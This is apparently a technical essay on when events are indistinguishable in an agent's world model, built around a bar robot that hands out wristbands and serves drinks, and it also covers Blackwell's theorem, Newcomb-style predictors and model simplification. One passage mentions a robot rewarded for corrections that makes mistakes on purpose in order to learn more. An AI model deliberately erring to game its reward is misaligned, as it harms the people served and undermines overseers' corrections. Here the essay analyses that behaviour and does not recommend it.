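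For example, the robot may inspect a guest who looked like an adult or one who looked like a minor. If the guest gets a wristband, the belief state is the same in both cases. The guest is certainly an adult and has a wristband, and there is no penalty, so how the guest looked no longer matters when the robot decides about the drink.

The guest's looks would matter if the reward depended on them. Suppose that the robot gets 1 for serving an adult who looked like a minor and loses 1 for serving an adult who looked like an adult. The two belief states are still identical, but the robot should now serve one guest and refuse the other. The designer has to add the guest's looks to the state for the belief state to be enough to choose the right action again. Similarly, the final belief state gives the indicator of any event that concerns the final state, but the indicator of an event that concerns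 an earlier turn may require the full history.

*Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011) gives a general condition for when a summary can replace the history. The summary must give the same probabilities as the full history for the current state, and for the next observation after each action. Belief states meet this condition in the standard model, but Hauskrecht notes that they can fail to meet it when observations or actions are delayed. For example, if a robot has sent a command that takes effect two turns later, the command affects what will happen even though the current state doesn't record it.

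A single best guess at the state is usually not enough to choose the right action. "Adult" is the most probable age both for a guest who only looks adult and for one who has shown ID. Suppose the reward is 1 for serving an adult and −3 for serving a minor. The robot should serve the guest with ID but not the other, who is an adult with probability 2/3, because serving that guest has an expected reward of 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = −1/3.

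### What the robot learns depends on what it does

"The guest is an adult" and "the guest is a minor" are distinguishable in the robot's model, but how well the robot separates adults from minors depends on its policy. If it asks every guest for ID, its final probability that the guest is an adult is always 0 or 1. If it never asks, most of its histories could belong to either an adult or a minor, and it learns for certain which one the guest is only when the human corrects a mistake.

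A robot that makes more mistakes gets more corrections, and so learns more guests' ages. A robot that gives wristbands only to guests who look adult learns the age of 1 guest in 300, while one that makes mistakes on purpose, like the robot rewarded for corrections, learns the age of 1 in 150. Among robots that don't ask for ID, the one that learns the most ages is therefore the worst at its first job. Whether the extra knowledge justifies the extra mistakes depends on how useful that knowledge is.

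### What a distinction is worth

Consider just the drink, and leave out the wristband and the human. The robot gets 1 for serving an adult, −1 for serving a minor and 0 for refusing. If the guest is an adult with probability $b$, serving has an expected reward of $b - (1 - b) = 2b - 1$. The robot should serve when this is above zero, so the best it can do is

$$V(b) = \max(0,\ 2b - 1)$$

What it can earn depends on what it observes first:

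| Observation | Probability that the guest is an adult | Best action | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | Serve or refuse | 0 |
| Looks | 2/3 or 1/3 | Serve guests who look adult | 1/6 |
| ID | 1 or 0 | Serve guests who are adults | 1/2 |

If the robot judges guests by looks alone, it serves half of them at an expected reward of 1/3 each, which averages 1/6 over all guests. If it checks ID, it serves the half who are adults and gets 1 for each, which averages 1/2. Checking ID therefore raises the expected reward per guest by 1/3.

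Armstrong and O'Rourke set the cost of asking for ID at 1, so it isn't worth it. It wouldn't be worth it for any belief the robot could have about the guest. A robot that checks ID can expect a reward of $b$, because it serves the guest exactly when the guest is an adult. Without the check, it gets $V(b)$. The difference is

$$b - \max(0,\ 2b - 1) = \min(b,\ 1 - b)$$

This is never more than 1/2. Even a huge penalty for serving minors wouldn't make the check worthwhile, because the robot can always avoid the penalty by refusing to serve, and a check can gain it at most the reward for one drink. But if the guest orders four drinks over the evening, a single check is worth 4/3 to a robot that has seen only the guest's looks, and the robot should ask for ID.

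Kaelbling and colleagues explain the value of information by the shape of $V$. The expected reward of any fixed plan is a straight line in $b$. $V$ is the upper edge of all these lines, so it can only bend upwards. An observation moves the belief, here from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, without changing its average. Because $V$ bends upwards, its average over the new beliefs is at least its value at the old one. An agent that can use or ignore an observation, and gives up no reward to get it, therefore never loses by it on average. If getting the observation does reduce the agent's reward, the reduction may be larger than the benefit.

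An agent gains nothing from an observation that can't change its next action. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an earlier action non-informative when the robot already knows what it will do next, whatever it observes. In the version with the wristband and the human check, suppose a guest looks like a minor. If the robot gives this guest a wristband, the human removes it with probability 1/150, and the robot then knows that the guest is a minor. But it would have refused the drink anyway, so this knowledge is worth nothing. If the robot withholds the wristband, the human adds one with probability 1/300, and the robot then knows that the guest is an adult. It serves a drink that it would otherwise have refused, so the check is worth 1/300. The robot therefore earns more from drinks by withholding the wristband, even though it learns the guest's age half as often.

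### Blackwell's theorem

These losses depend on the rewards. In 1951, David Blackwell proved that one source of information, A, is at least as good as another, B, whatever the rewards are, exactly when B is a garbling of A. This means that someone who sees only A's signal could follow a fixed random rule to produce signals with the same probabilities as B's in every state.

Looks are a garbling of ID in this sense. If we check the guest's ID to see whether they are an adult or a minor, and report the opposite 1 time in 3, we report "looks adult" with probability 2/3 for an adult and 1/3 for a minor. These are the same probabilities as in the robot's model. Having no observation is a garbling of looks, since we can ignore the signal.

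According to Blackwell's theorem, the following statements are equivalent:

- B is a garbling of A.
- For every set of actions and rewards, an agent that observes A can expect at least as much as one that observes B.
- Any pattern of behaviour that an agent could achieve with B, it could also achieve with A. A pattern here means the probability of each action in each state.

A robot that checks ID can copy one that goes by looks by serving adults with probability 2/3 and minors with probability 1/3, which earns the same 1/6. Because it can always copy, it can do at least as well under any rewards. It is harder to prove the converse, that if B is not a garbling of A, then B is better than A for some decision.

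Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. Suppose that a third of adults have grey hair and no minors do. A robot that sees only hair colour serves the grey-haired guests and earns 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, the same as with looks. If the penalty for serving a minor rises from 1 to 3, the robot has to refuse everyone with looks and earns nothing, but with hair colour it still earns 1/6. If the penalty falls to 0.8, the robot earns 1/5 with looks and still earns 1/6 with hair colour. Each source is better for some rewards, so neither is a garbling of the other.

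Garbling also can't separate indistinguishable events. If two events are equally probable after every signal from A, they are equally probable after every signal from B, because an event's probability given B's signal is an average of its probabilities given the signals from A that could have produced it. This extends the earlier result, that merging the cells of a partition can't separate two events, to sensors that make random errors. A designer can therefore make the agent's sensors noisier without making indistinguishable events distinguishable, provided the noise depends only on the original signal. If one of two sealed coins also affected the noise, the noisy sensor would give the agent evidence about that coin.

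### Choosing which observations to buy

Blackwell's theorem compares sources of information that we already have. Konsta and colleagues ask which observations a designer should provide on a limited budget. They start with a model that has one or more goal states and charges the agent for each step. The designer sorts the other states into at most $B$ groups, and the agent observes only which group it is in. Can the agent then reach a goal at an expected cost of no more than a threshold $\tau$? (They call this cost a reward, but the agent tries to minimise it.)

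In one example, an agent starts on a random square of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. If it always knows where it is, it needs 2.25 steps on average. It can match this with two sensors, on the two squares above the goal, by going right until it meets a sensor and then going down. If the sensors are on the top middle and top right squares instead, an agent without memory needs 2.75 steps on average.

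Another example shows that it matters which states share an observation, not just how many observations there are. The agent starts at random in one of four places on a line, two on each side of the goal. If every move succeeds and the agent observes which side it is on, it needs 1.5 steps on average. If it instead observes only its distance from the goal, there are still two possible observations. But an agent that acts only on its latest observation, without randomising, must then move in the same direction from both places next to the goal, so it never reaches the goal from one of them. If it tosses a fair coin for each move, it needs 5 steps on average. An agent with memory can average 2.25 steps, because it can tell which side it is on after its first move.

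Konsta and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve the designer's problem in every case if the agent may use its whole history. They show that such an algorithm could also decide whether some policy in a given POMDP keeps the expected cost below a threshold, which Madani and colleagues had already proved impossible. The difficulty comes from runs of unlimited length. If a model has a fixed number of turns, as the wristband robot's does, a designer could in principle try every grouping and every deterministic policy.

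The problem becomes solvable if the agent acts only on its latest observation. If it must also act without randomness, the problem is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in general. If the agent may randomise, solving the problem takes an amount of computer memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

For agents without memory or randomness, they also find the smallest number of different observations an agent needs to perform as well as if it saw every state. Take a best strategy for an agent that sees every state, and label each state with the action the strategy takes there. An agent that observes only these labels can perform just as well, so the designer can minimize the number of observations by finding a best strategy that uses the fewest different actions. On the grid, "right" and "down" are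 enough. The agent needs to tell two states apart only if the strategy takes different actions in them, which is a much weaker requirement than telling apart every pair of distinguishable events.

### An agent that forgets

An agent that forgets part of its history can condition its actions on less than it has observed. The standard example is the absent-minded driver from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). There are two junctions on a driver's way home. Exiting at the first gives a payoff of 0, exiting at the second gives 4, and driving past both gives 1. The junctions look alike, and the driver can't remember whether one has already gone by.

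A driver with a good memory would continue at the first junction, exit at the second and get 4. The absent-minded driver has to use the same rule at both. Always exiting pays 0 and always continuing pays 1. But suppose that the driver continues with probability $p$ at each junction. The driver then exits at the second junction with probability $p(1-p)$ and passes both with probability $p^2$, for an expected payoff of

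$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Randomising therefore helps the driver, but it would not help an agent that remembers its whole history, because after each history at least one action is best and the agent can take it.

Researchers disagree about what the driver should believe at a junction. Suppose a driver hasn't thought of randomising and plans to continue at both junctions. On reaching one, the driver might think it equally likely to be the first or the second. Futility Closet's *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (2016) calculates that exiting now would then have an expected payoff of 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, twice that of driving on. The driver now wants to abandon the plan without having learned anything important, which Piccione and Rubinstein present as a paradox. *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) replies that planning ahead and deciding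 at a junction involve different considerations but don't conflict. The best random plan supports this reply. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second junction two thirds as often as the first, so any given junction is the first with probability 3/5. If the driver changes only the present choice and keeps to the plan at the other junction, exiting has an expected payoff of 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing has an expected payoff of 2 from the first junction and 1 from the second, and 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 is also 8/5, so the driver has no reason to change the plan. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* objects to the set-up and argues that we should always describe decisions so that no information set contains two points on the same path.

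The driver's belief depends on the driver's own plan, just as the forgetful robot had to know its own policy to interpret a wristband. Neither problem arises for an agent with a full memory.

### When seeing an event is not enough to condition on it

So far, the agent could safely treat whatever it had observed as settled and choose the best action from there. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) defines observation in a way that shows when this is safe. The definition is in a part of the paper that Garrabrant describes as speculative.

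A finite factored set is a finite set of possible worlds, $S$, together with factors that describe them like coordinates. Each combination of values, one from each factor, picks out exactly one world. Two partitions of $S$ are orthogonal, written $\perp$, if they depend on no factor in common. Garrabrant proves that two partitions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent.

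Let the partition $A$ represent the agent's options, let $W$ represent everything it cares about, and let $E$ be an event. $X_E$ is the partition into worlds where $E$ holds and worlds where it fails. The agent observes $E$ if both of these conditions hold:

1. $A \perp X_E$: its choice doesn't affect whether $E$ holds.
2. $A \perp W \mid S \setminus E$: if $E$ fails, its choice doesn't affect anything it cares about.

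An agent that meets both conditions can choose as if $E$ were certain. If $E$ is true, the assumption is correct, and if $E$ is false, the choice makes no difference.

The robot at the bar meets the conditions if it checks ID. We can describe its world with three factors: the guest's age, what the robot does if the ID shows an adult, and what it does if the ID shows a minor. Each factor has two values, so there are eight possible worlds. Let $A$ be what the robot does for adults, and $E$ the event that the guest is an adult. $A$ doesn't affect the guest's age, and it has no effect if the guest is a minor. Without the ID check, the robot can only choose whether to serve or refuse whoever is there. That choice also matters if the guest is a minor, so condition 2 fails, and the robot does not observe that the guest is an adult.

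The conditions can also fail when the agent sees the event plainly. Garrabrant mentions two thought experiments where this happens, both involving a predictor that knows how the agent would act.

In Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem, an agent faces two see-through boxes. The first holds \$1,000. A predictor has put \$1,000,000 in the second if it predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose the agent sees the million. If it treats this as settled, it should take both boxes and get \$1,001,000. But if the predictor is reliable, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million finds the second box empty and gets only \$1,000, while an agent that would take only the second box gets the million. Condition 1 fails because the agent's choice affects whether the second box is full.

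In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, the predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for \$100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent \$10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. Suppose the agent sees tails. Its choice can't affect the coin, so condition 1 holds. Condition 2 fails because the same choice determines what the agent would have received after heads. An agent that takes tails as settled refuses to pay and saves \$100. Before the toss, however, the expected payoff is (10,000 − 100) ÷ 2 = \$4,950 for an agent that would pay and \$0 for one that would refuse.

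Under Garrabrant's definition, the agent can't justify taking both boxes, or refusing to pay the \$100, just by citing what it sees. The definition doesn't settle whether the agent should take one box or pay, which is a question for decision theory.

In a world model as defined here, conditioning on the history is always safe. The probability of a history is a product that includes the probabilities of the agent's actions, and the probability of an action after history $h$ appears only in the products for histories that continue $h$. Changing that action therefore can't affect whether $h$ occurs, or what happens if it doesn't. This no longer holds with a predictor, which responds to what the agent would do after a history that may never occur, whereas the transitions and observations in a world model depend only on states and actions. It also fails in the absent-minded driver problem, which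 has no predictor, because the driver's rule for the second junction also determines whether the driver gets there.

A designer can still fit a predictor into a world model by making the agent's first action the choice of a whole plan. The predictor then responds to an action the agent has already taken, which is an ordinary transition. But the agent makes its decision before it sees the box or the coin, so it cannot condition that decision on either.

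## Checking whether the result survives a change of model

Whether two events are indistinguishable depends on the world model, so a designer who changes the model has to test them again. The designer might add a possibility the model left out, replace the model with another that fits the agent's observations equally well, or merge states to make the model smaller.

### Adding a possibility: the unaided drink

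Without the third action at the bar, "the robot gave a drink" and "the guest has a drink" have the same indicator on all 24 complete histories of the wristband robot's model. This depends on the assumption that guests can only get drinks from the robot. Suppose instead that a guest whom the robot refuses finds a drink unaided one time in ten, perhaps because a friend hands one over. Each of the 12 histories of the first turn can then end in three ways, which makes 36 complete histories:

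| End of the history | Probability, given the robot's action | "The robot gave a drink" | "The guest has a drink" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot serves, guest has a drink | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot refuses, guest has none | 9/10 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot refuses, guest has a drink | 1/10 | 0 | 1 |

The indicators stay the same on the 24 old histories, but the events are now distinguishable because 12 histories that used to be impossible have become possible. If the robot serves a share $q$ of the guests, it gives a guest a drink with probability $q$, but the guest has a drink with probability $q + (1-q)/10$.

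This can change the robot's best action. Suppose the first reward is 1 if an adult has a drink and −1 if a minor has one, and the guest is an adult with probability 2/3. Serving is then worth 1/3, and refusing is worth 1/30 because the guest may find a drink anyway. Suppose the second reward counts only the drinks the robot gives out. Serving is still worth 1/3, but refusing is worth 0. Serving is therefore better by 0.3 under the first reward and by about 0.33 under the second. If the robot also loses 0.32 for each drink it serves, it should refuse the guest under the first reward and serve under the second. In the old model, it should serve under both.

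The events would remain distinguishable even if the robot couldn't see whether the guest had a drink, because after a refusal their indicators would be 0 and 0.1. But the indicators would differ by at most 0.1 on any history, whereas for a robot that sees the drink, they differ by 1 on some histories.

Adding a possibility in this way can't make distinguishable events indistinguishable, because the old histories are still possible and the indicators still disagree wherever they did before. A designer who relies on two events being indistinguishable should therefore look at the histories the model excludes and ask how certain it is that they can't happen.

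Some additions to a model are harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke, for example, add a hidden variable for the human's checks. This does not change the probability of any history, so the enlarged model is equivalent to the original.

### Models that one agent cannot tell apart

Armstrong defines this relation between models exactly. Two models $\mu$ and $\mu^*$ with the same actions and observations are equivalent if, for all histories $h$ and $h'$ and every policy $\pi$,

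$$\mu(h' \mid h, \pi) = \mu^*(h' \mid h, \pi)$$

If this holds only for histories of up to $m$ turns, the models are $m$-equivalent. The definition doesn't involve states, so equivalent models can have entirely different states.

He illustrates it with three small models. In each of them the agent makes one choice, between actions $a^0$ and $a^1$. Action $a^0$ leads to outcome $s^{00}$ or $s^{01}$, and $a^1$ leads to $s^{10}$ or $s^{11}$. The agent sees the outcome and the run ends. The models differ in when chance decides the outcomes, and in whether it decides them separately:

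- In the late model, there is one starting state, and chance decides the outcome after the agent acts.
- The mixed model is the earlier example with two equally likely starting states that look the same. The starting state decides what $a^0$ leads to, but chance still decides the outcome of $a^1$ afterwards.
- In the linked model, there are again two equally likely starting states that look the same, but the starting state decides both outcomes. One leads to $s^{00}$ or $s^{10}$, depending on the action, and the other to $s^{01}$ or $s^{11}$.

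The agent is like someone who can uncover only one of two coins. In the linked model, the coins always show the same face, but the agent can't discover this by uncovering one. In all three models, each action has two possible outcomes, each with probability 1/2, so the models are equivalent.

The models still differ on what would have happened under the other action. Suppose the agent takes $a^1$ and gets $s^{11}$. The probability that $a^0$ would have led to $s^{00}$ is 1/2 in the late and mixed models, because the outcome of $a^1$ is no evidence about the outcome of $a^0$. It is 0 in the linked model, because the world must have started in the state from which $a^0$ leads to $s^{01}$. No observation by a single agent can show which answer is right, and repeating the run doesn't help, since the agent can take only one of the two actions each time.

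### Several agents in one world

Two agents could settle it if they shared a world and took different actions. Armstrong defines a shared world using an environment policy, a script that fixes every chance event in advance. The script specifies the starting state, the observation for each state and turn, and the next state for each combination of state, action and turn. Its probability is the product of its entries' probabilities. Agents share a world if they share a script, so two agents in the same state on the same turn who take the same action always reach the same next state.

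Two models are counterfactually equivalent if any group of agents sharing a script would jointly see the same things with the same probabilities. For agents with policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, the probability that they see the histories $h_1, \dots, h_n$ is

$$\sum_{e} \mu(e) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mu(h_i \mid e, \pi_i)$$

where the sum runs over all scripts $e$. This must be the same in both models for every choice of policies and histories. With $n = 1$ the condition reduces to ordinary equivalence, so counterfactually equivalent models are always equivalent.

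The converse is false, as the three models show:

| $a^0$ leads to | $a^1$ leads to | Late model | Mixed model | Linked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s^{00}$ | $s^{10}$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| $s^{00}$ | $s^{11}$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| $s^{01}$ | $s^{10}$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| $s^{01}$ | $s^{11}$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The late and mixed models are counterfactually equivalent to each other but not to the linked model. If one agent takes $a^0$ and another takes $a^1$, they see one of the two middle combinations half the time in the late and mixed models, and never in the linked model. Ten shared runs without a middle combination would have a probability of 1/1,024 in the late and mixed models, so they would be strong evidence for the linked model.

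Armstrong and O'Rourke's enlarged robot model passes this stricter test. On the first turn, chance affects the result of only one action for a guest of a given age (withholding the wristband from an adult, or giving one to a minor), so there are no two chance results for the hidden variable to link.

### Which indistinguishable events survive the replacement

Let $X$ be the event "$a^0$ leads, or would have led, to $s^{00}$", and let $Y$ be "$a^1$ leads, or would have led, to $s^{10}$". These events concern actions the agent may not have taken, so we have to count the script as part of the run. Their indicators are:

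| Outcome the agent sees | $X$, late or mixed | $Y$, late or mixed | $X$, linked | $Y$, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s^{00}$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| $s^{01}$ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| $s^{10}$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $s^{11}$ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

$X$ and $Y$ are the same event in the linked model but distinguishable in the late and mixed models. A designer can therefore reverse the test's result by switching to an equivalent model, though the agent would never notice the switch.

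The choice of model also affects the expected value of some rewards. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 if it takes $a^1$ and reaches $s^{11}$ when $a^0$ would have led to $s^{00}$. Taking $a^1$ then has an expected reward of 1/4 in the late and mixed models and 0 in the linked model. The designer can't determine which figure is right from the agent's observations, and so needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the world produces the outcomes.

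If an event depends only on the agent's actions and observations, its indicator is the same in all equivalent models, because the history determines whether it happened. If it concerns what the agent would have observed after other actions, its indicator is the same in all counterfactually equivalent models. But neither kind of equivalence guarantees the same indicator for an event that nobody could observe. For example, giving one of two fair coins in the sealed box a 60% chance of heads makes them distinguishable, but the new model is still counterfactually equivalent to the old one.

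### Moving all the chance to the start

Scripts also help explain how Armstrong builds the counterfactually equivalent model described earlier, in which chance affects only the starting state. Each state of the new model consists of a state of the old model, a script and the turn number. At the start, chance picks a script according to its probability in the old model. From then on, the script determines each next state and observation. The turn number is necessary because the script may give different results for the same state and action on different turns.

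Under the same script, an agent sees exactly the same thing in the new model as in the old one. Each script also has the same probability in both models, so every term in the sum for joint histories is the same, and the models are counterfactually equivalent.

There are so many states because there are so many conceivable scripts. The late model has five states and two actions, so it has ten state-action pairs. Each pair could lead to any of the five states, and any of the five could be the starting state, so there are $5^{11}$ scripts. Each new state also records one of five old states and one of two turn numbers, which brings the number of new states to $5^{12} \times 2 = 488{,}281{,}250$. Armstrong's figure doesn't include the part of the script that fixes observations. Counting every conceivable version of that part would multiply the total by $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million.

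Almost none of these states can occur. Only four scripts have a probability above zero, one for each row of the table of joint outcomes. Under each script, the world can be in three states: the start, the outcome of $a^0$ or the outcome of $a^1$, which makes 12 reachable states in total. Each outcome appears under two of the scripts, but the run is over by then, so the script no longer matters. Merging these duplicates leaves four starting states and four outcomes, which are the eight states of the model Armstrong builds by hand.

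A model can have many counterfactually equivalent models of this deterministic kind. Does it matter which one we use? Armstrong's universality result shows that for one class of functions it doesn't. He calls a function $P$ on histories a pure learning process if some such model $\mu^*$ has constants $p_s$ between 0 and 1 for which

$$P(h) = \sum_{s} p_s\, \mu^*(s_0 = s \mid h)$$

So $P$ is an average of constants, one for each starting state, weighted by what the agent believes about the starting state. For example, in the eight-state model, the indicator of $X$ has constant 1 for the two starting states from which $a^0$ leads to $s^{00}$, and 0 for the other two. By the theorem, every other deterministic model that is counterfactually equivalent to the original can produce the same function $P$ with its own choice of constants.

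To prove it, Armstrong groups the starting states that would give the agent the same history under every deterministic policy. Each group has the same total probability in all these models. To carry $P$ over to a new model, he gives each starting state in a group the weighted average of the group's old constants.

Taking this average can erase the difference between two events. Suppose we add two hidden fair coins to the eight-state model, which raises the number of starting states from 4 to 16. "The first coin landed heads" has a constant of 1 for eight of these and 0 for the rest. If we return to the model without coins, each group averages to 1/2, so all four constants are 1/2, and the same is true for the second coin. Both indicators survive, but nothing in the smaller model corresponds to one coin landing heads and the other tails.

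### Merging states

Removing the 12-state model's duplicates was an example of bisimulation, a standard way to simplify a model. We sort the states into groups so that any two states in the same group give each observation with the same probability and, after each action, have the same probability of leading into each group. We can then replace each group with a single state to get an equivalent model.

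*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) uses bisimulation to look for small models in which to test AI agents before deployment. Its models are more general than the ones used here, because the observation and the next state may be correlated even once the present state and action are known. The paper's definition checks the probabilities of observations and of next groups separately, which isn't enough in that case. For any given observation, states in the same group must also lead to each next group with the same probability, which the paper's proofs assume. In the world models used here, the observation depends only on the state, so the two separate checks are enough.

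Bisimulation preserves equivalence, but it can break counterfactual equivalence. Suppose $a^0$ leads to state $u$ and $a^1$ to state $v$, the two states look the same, and each then leads to a win or a loss with equal probability. We can merge $u$ and $v$ without any single agent noticing. Before the merger, however, an agent in $u$ and an agent in $v$ get different results half the time, because the script has a separate entry for each state. After the merger, they are in the same state and always get the same result.

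Merging also doesn't always produce the smallest model. The four starting states of the eight-state model look the same, but no two of them lead to the same outcomes under both actions, so we can't merge any of them. We can't merge any states in the mixed and linked models either, which have six states each. Yet the late model is equivalent to all of these and has only five states. The model that bisimulation produces therefore depends on which equivalent model we start from.

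Rosas and colleagues explain that bisimulation removes a state only if it duplicates another, but a state can also be redundant because it matches a combination of others. The eight-state model contains such a combination. Here $[i,j]$ denotes the starting state from which $a^0$ leads to $s^{0i}$ and $a^1$ leads to $s^{1j}$. An even mixture of $[0,0]$ and $[1,1]$ gives the agent the same probabilities as an even mixture of $[0,1]$ and $[1,0]$, although all four states are different.

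They also give a theorem that a model without any such redundancy is as small as possible, but as stated, this is too strong. The linked model has no redundancy among its six states, yet the late model gives a single agent the same histories with only five. The theorem holds if the smaller model must match the larger one from every starting state, not just from the given starting probabilities. The late model can't do this because it cannot make $s^{00}$ certain after $a^0$.

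One way to remove these combinations is to allow negative "probabilities". We can drop $[0,0]$ and represent it as $[0,1]$ plus $[1,0]$ minus $[1,1]$, which gives the right probabilities for every outcome. Rosas and colleagues show that we can always remove redundant combinations this way. But we can then no longer run the model by drawing states at random, since nothing can happen with probability −1. We also can no longer interpret its states as ways the world might be, so the model is poorly suited to identifying events.

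### Why merging belief states works

Merging belief states instead of states always leads to the same model. In the eight-state model, an agent that hasn't acted yet has only one possible belief state, which gives each starting state a probability of 1/4. After it acts, it is certain of one of the four outcomes. That makes five belief states. The late, mixed and linked models each have five too, with the same probabilities for everything the agent could observe next.

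Rosas and colleagues prove this for every model whose states contain no information about the agent's future observations beyond what the agent's history provides. They call such models predictive. A model whose states are belief states is predictive, because the agent's history determines its belief state. The eight-state model isn't predictive, because its starting state determines outcomes that the agent can't yet foresee.

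This merging produces the epsilon-transducer. We can also build it directly from the agent's histories, by grouping two histories together if they give the same probabilities for all future observations under every sequence of actions. Each group is called an instrumental state. In a predictive model, each state gives the same predictions as the histories that lead to it. Merging states with the same predictions therefore produces the same groups of histories, whichever predictive model we start from.

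The epsilon-transducer is the smallest predictive model, but it can be much larger than the model we started with. Rosas and colleagues point out that a model with finitely many states can have an epsilon-transducer with infinitely many, because the agent may keep arriving at new belief states that lead to different predictions.

### A deck of cards

Rosas and colleagues illustrate simplification with a robot that handles a deck of cards and sees only the colour of the top card. On each turn, it either moves the top card to the bottom or shuffles the deck. We assume that the deck has 52 cards and starts out shuffled. Rosas and colleagues give the number of possible orders as 13!, but a 52-card deck has 52!, or about $8 \times 10^{67}$.

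The events "the queen of hearts is on top" and "the ace of diamonds is on top", both at the end of the run, are indistinguishable, although they can never both happen. Each has an indicator of 1/26 after a history that ends in red and 0 after one that ends in black. This is true however much the robot has seen, because swapping the two cards in any order of the deck gives an equally probable order with the same colours.

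Rosas and colleagues claim that the robot can forget the order and keep only the number of red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle. If it has seen $r$ red and $b$ black cards, the next new card is red with probability

$$\frac{26 - r}{52 - r - b}$$

Each count runs from 0 to 26, so there are at most $27^2 = 729$ pairs of counts. (They estimate about $13^2$.)

This works only until the robot has gone through the deck. It sees one card before its first move, so its 52nd move without a shuffle brings that card back to the top. By then, the counts are always 26 red and 26 black. A robot that remembers seeing red first knows the next card will be red, but a robot with only the counts can do no better than 1/2.

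The counts are enough in a run of at most 51 turns, but in a longer run they aren't enough even at the beginning. Suppose one robot has seen red and then black, and another has seen black and then red. They have the same counts and should make the same predictions for the next 50 cards. But if neither shuffles, they should make opposite predictions for the two cards after that, so the epsilon-transducer has to distinguish their histories. Just to cover robots that know the colour of every card, it needs one state for each order of 26 red and 26 black cards, or about $5 \times 10^{14}$ states. That is far fewer than 52! but far more than 729.

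The queen and the ace remain equally probable even in the faulty model. If the first card was red and the robot is about to make its 52nd move without a shuffle, each of the two will be on top with probability 1/26. Using the counts alone, the robot would give each a probability of 1/52, which is wrong but still the same for both.

### Events that a simplified model can't express

A simplified model can express an event about its present state only if the event never separates states that we have merged. A model that tracks only the colour of the top card can express "the top card is red" but not "the queen of hearts is on top", because it has no state for any particular card. We can still attach an indicator to the queen event by hand, setting it to 1/26 after red and 0 after black, which is enough to calculate the expected value of a prize on the queen.

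The indicators of two hidden events aren't enough to find the probability that both happen. Suppose that the top card is red and the robot moves 52 cards to the bottom without shuffling. If the queen of hearts was on top at the start, it is on top again at the end, so the probability that it was there both times is 1/26. The probability that the queen was on top at the start and the ace of diamonds at the end is 0. But "the queen is on top at the end" and "the ace is on top at the end" have the same indicator, and multiplying it by the indicator for the queen at the start would give 1/676 in both cases, so we need the full deck to get the right probabilities.

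We also need the model of the full deck if the robot's sensors might improve. With a camera that shows the suit of the top card, the queen of hearts would have a probability of 1/13 after a heart, and the ace of diamonds would have 0. The designer can find this out in that model by changing only the observation probabilities. The model of colours doesn't contain the suits, so the designer can't use it to test the events again.

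Simplifying can also remove facts that the reward depends on. Rosas and colleagues allow the agent's observations to include a reward signal, in which case bisimulation keeps states apart if they lead to different rewards. But if the agent never observes the reward, bisimulation can merge such states. For example, it would merge an adult and a minor at the bar if both had kept the robot's wristbands, even if the designer wanted to penalise the robot for serving minors.

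## Writing a reward in terms of events

A designer can define a reward in terms of any event in the world model, including one the agent never observes. The reward assigns a number to each complete history, and replacing an event in the definition with another that has the same indicator doesn't change those numbers.

### Rewards on complete histories

The usual kind of reward function, called Markovian, gives a number for each state or observation, and the agent's total is the sum. In the wristband robot's model, no Markovian reward on observations can express "gain 1 for serving a guest with a wristband, and lose 1 for serving a guest without one". The robot observes the wristband on one turn and the drink on the next. A guest who gets no drink should earn the robot nothing, with or without a wristband, so "wristband" and "no wristband" must have the same number. Serving a drink therefore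 earns the same total whether or not the guest has a wristband.

Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this problem by defining rewards on complete histories. The designer can still use a Markovian reward by adding up its values along the history.

The common alternative is to give the reward function a memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines, which store just enough of the past to make a reward Markovian again. In its mining example, the machine gives a reward of 1 if the agent has collected gold earlier and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. The robot's reward function would only need to store whether the guest has a wristband. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) explains that events enter such a machine through a labelling function, which lists the statements that are true of each step. This function reads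 the actual states, so an agent that can't see the states may not know which labels apply. With rewards on complete histories, the indicator function covers this case too.

### Building a reward out of events

An indicator function gives each complete history a number from 0 to 1, so it is already a reward function. An agent that maximises $I_X$ makes $X$ as probable as it can. To make different rewards apply after different events, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a weighted sum:

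$$R(h) = I_{X_0}(h)\,R_0(h) + I_{X_1}(h)\,R_1(h) + \dots + I_{X_l}(h)\,R_l(h)$$

The reward is a sum over events, with each event's reward weighted by the probability that the event happened. If the events are observable and exactly one of them happens, the sum equals that event's reward, but if they are hidden, it is a weighted average of the rewards.

The robot's reward has two parts. The first concerns the wristbands. The robot loses 1 for a penalty and 1 for asking for ID:

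$$R_a = -I_{\text{penalty}} - I_{\text{ID}}$$

The second concerns the drinks. The robot gains 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one:

$$R_d = I_{\text{drink}}\,I_{\text{band}} - I_{\text{drink}}\,(1 - I_{\text{band}}) = I_{\text{drink}}\,(2 I_{\text{band}} - 1)$$

Multiplying the indicators is safe here because the robot observes both the drink and the wristband.

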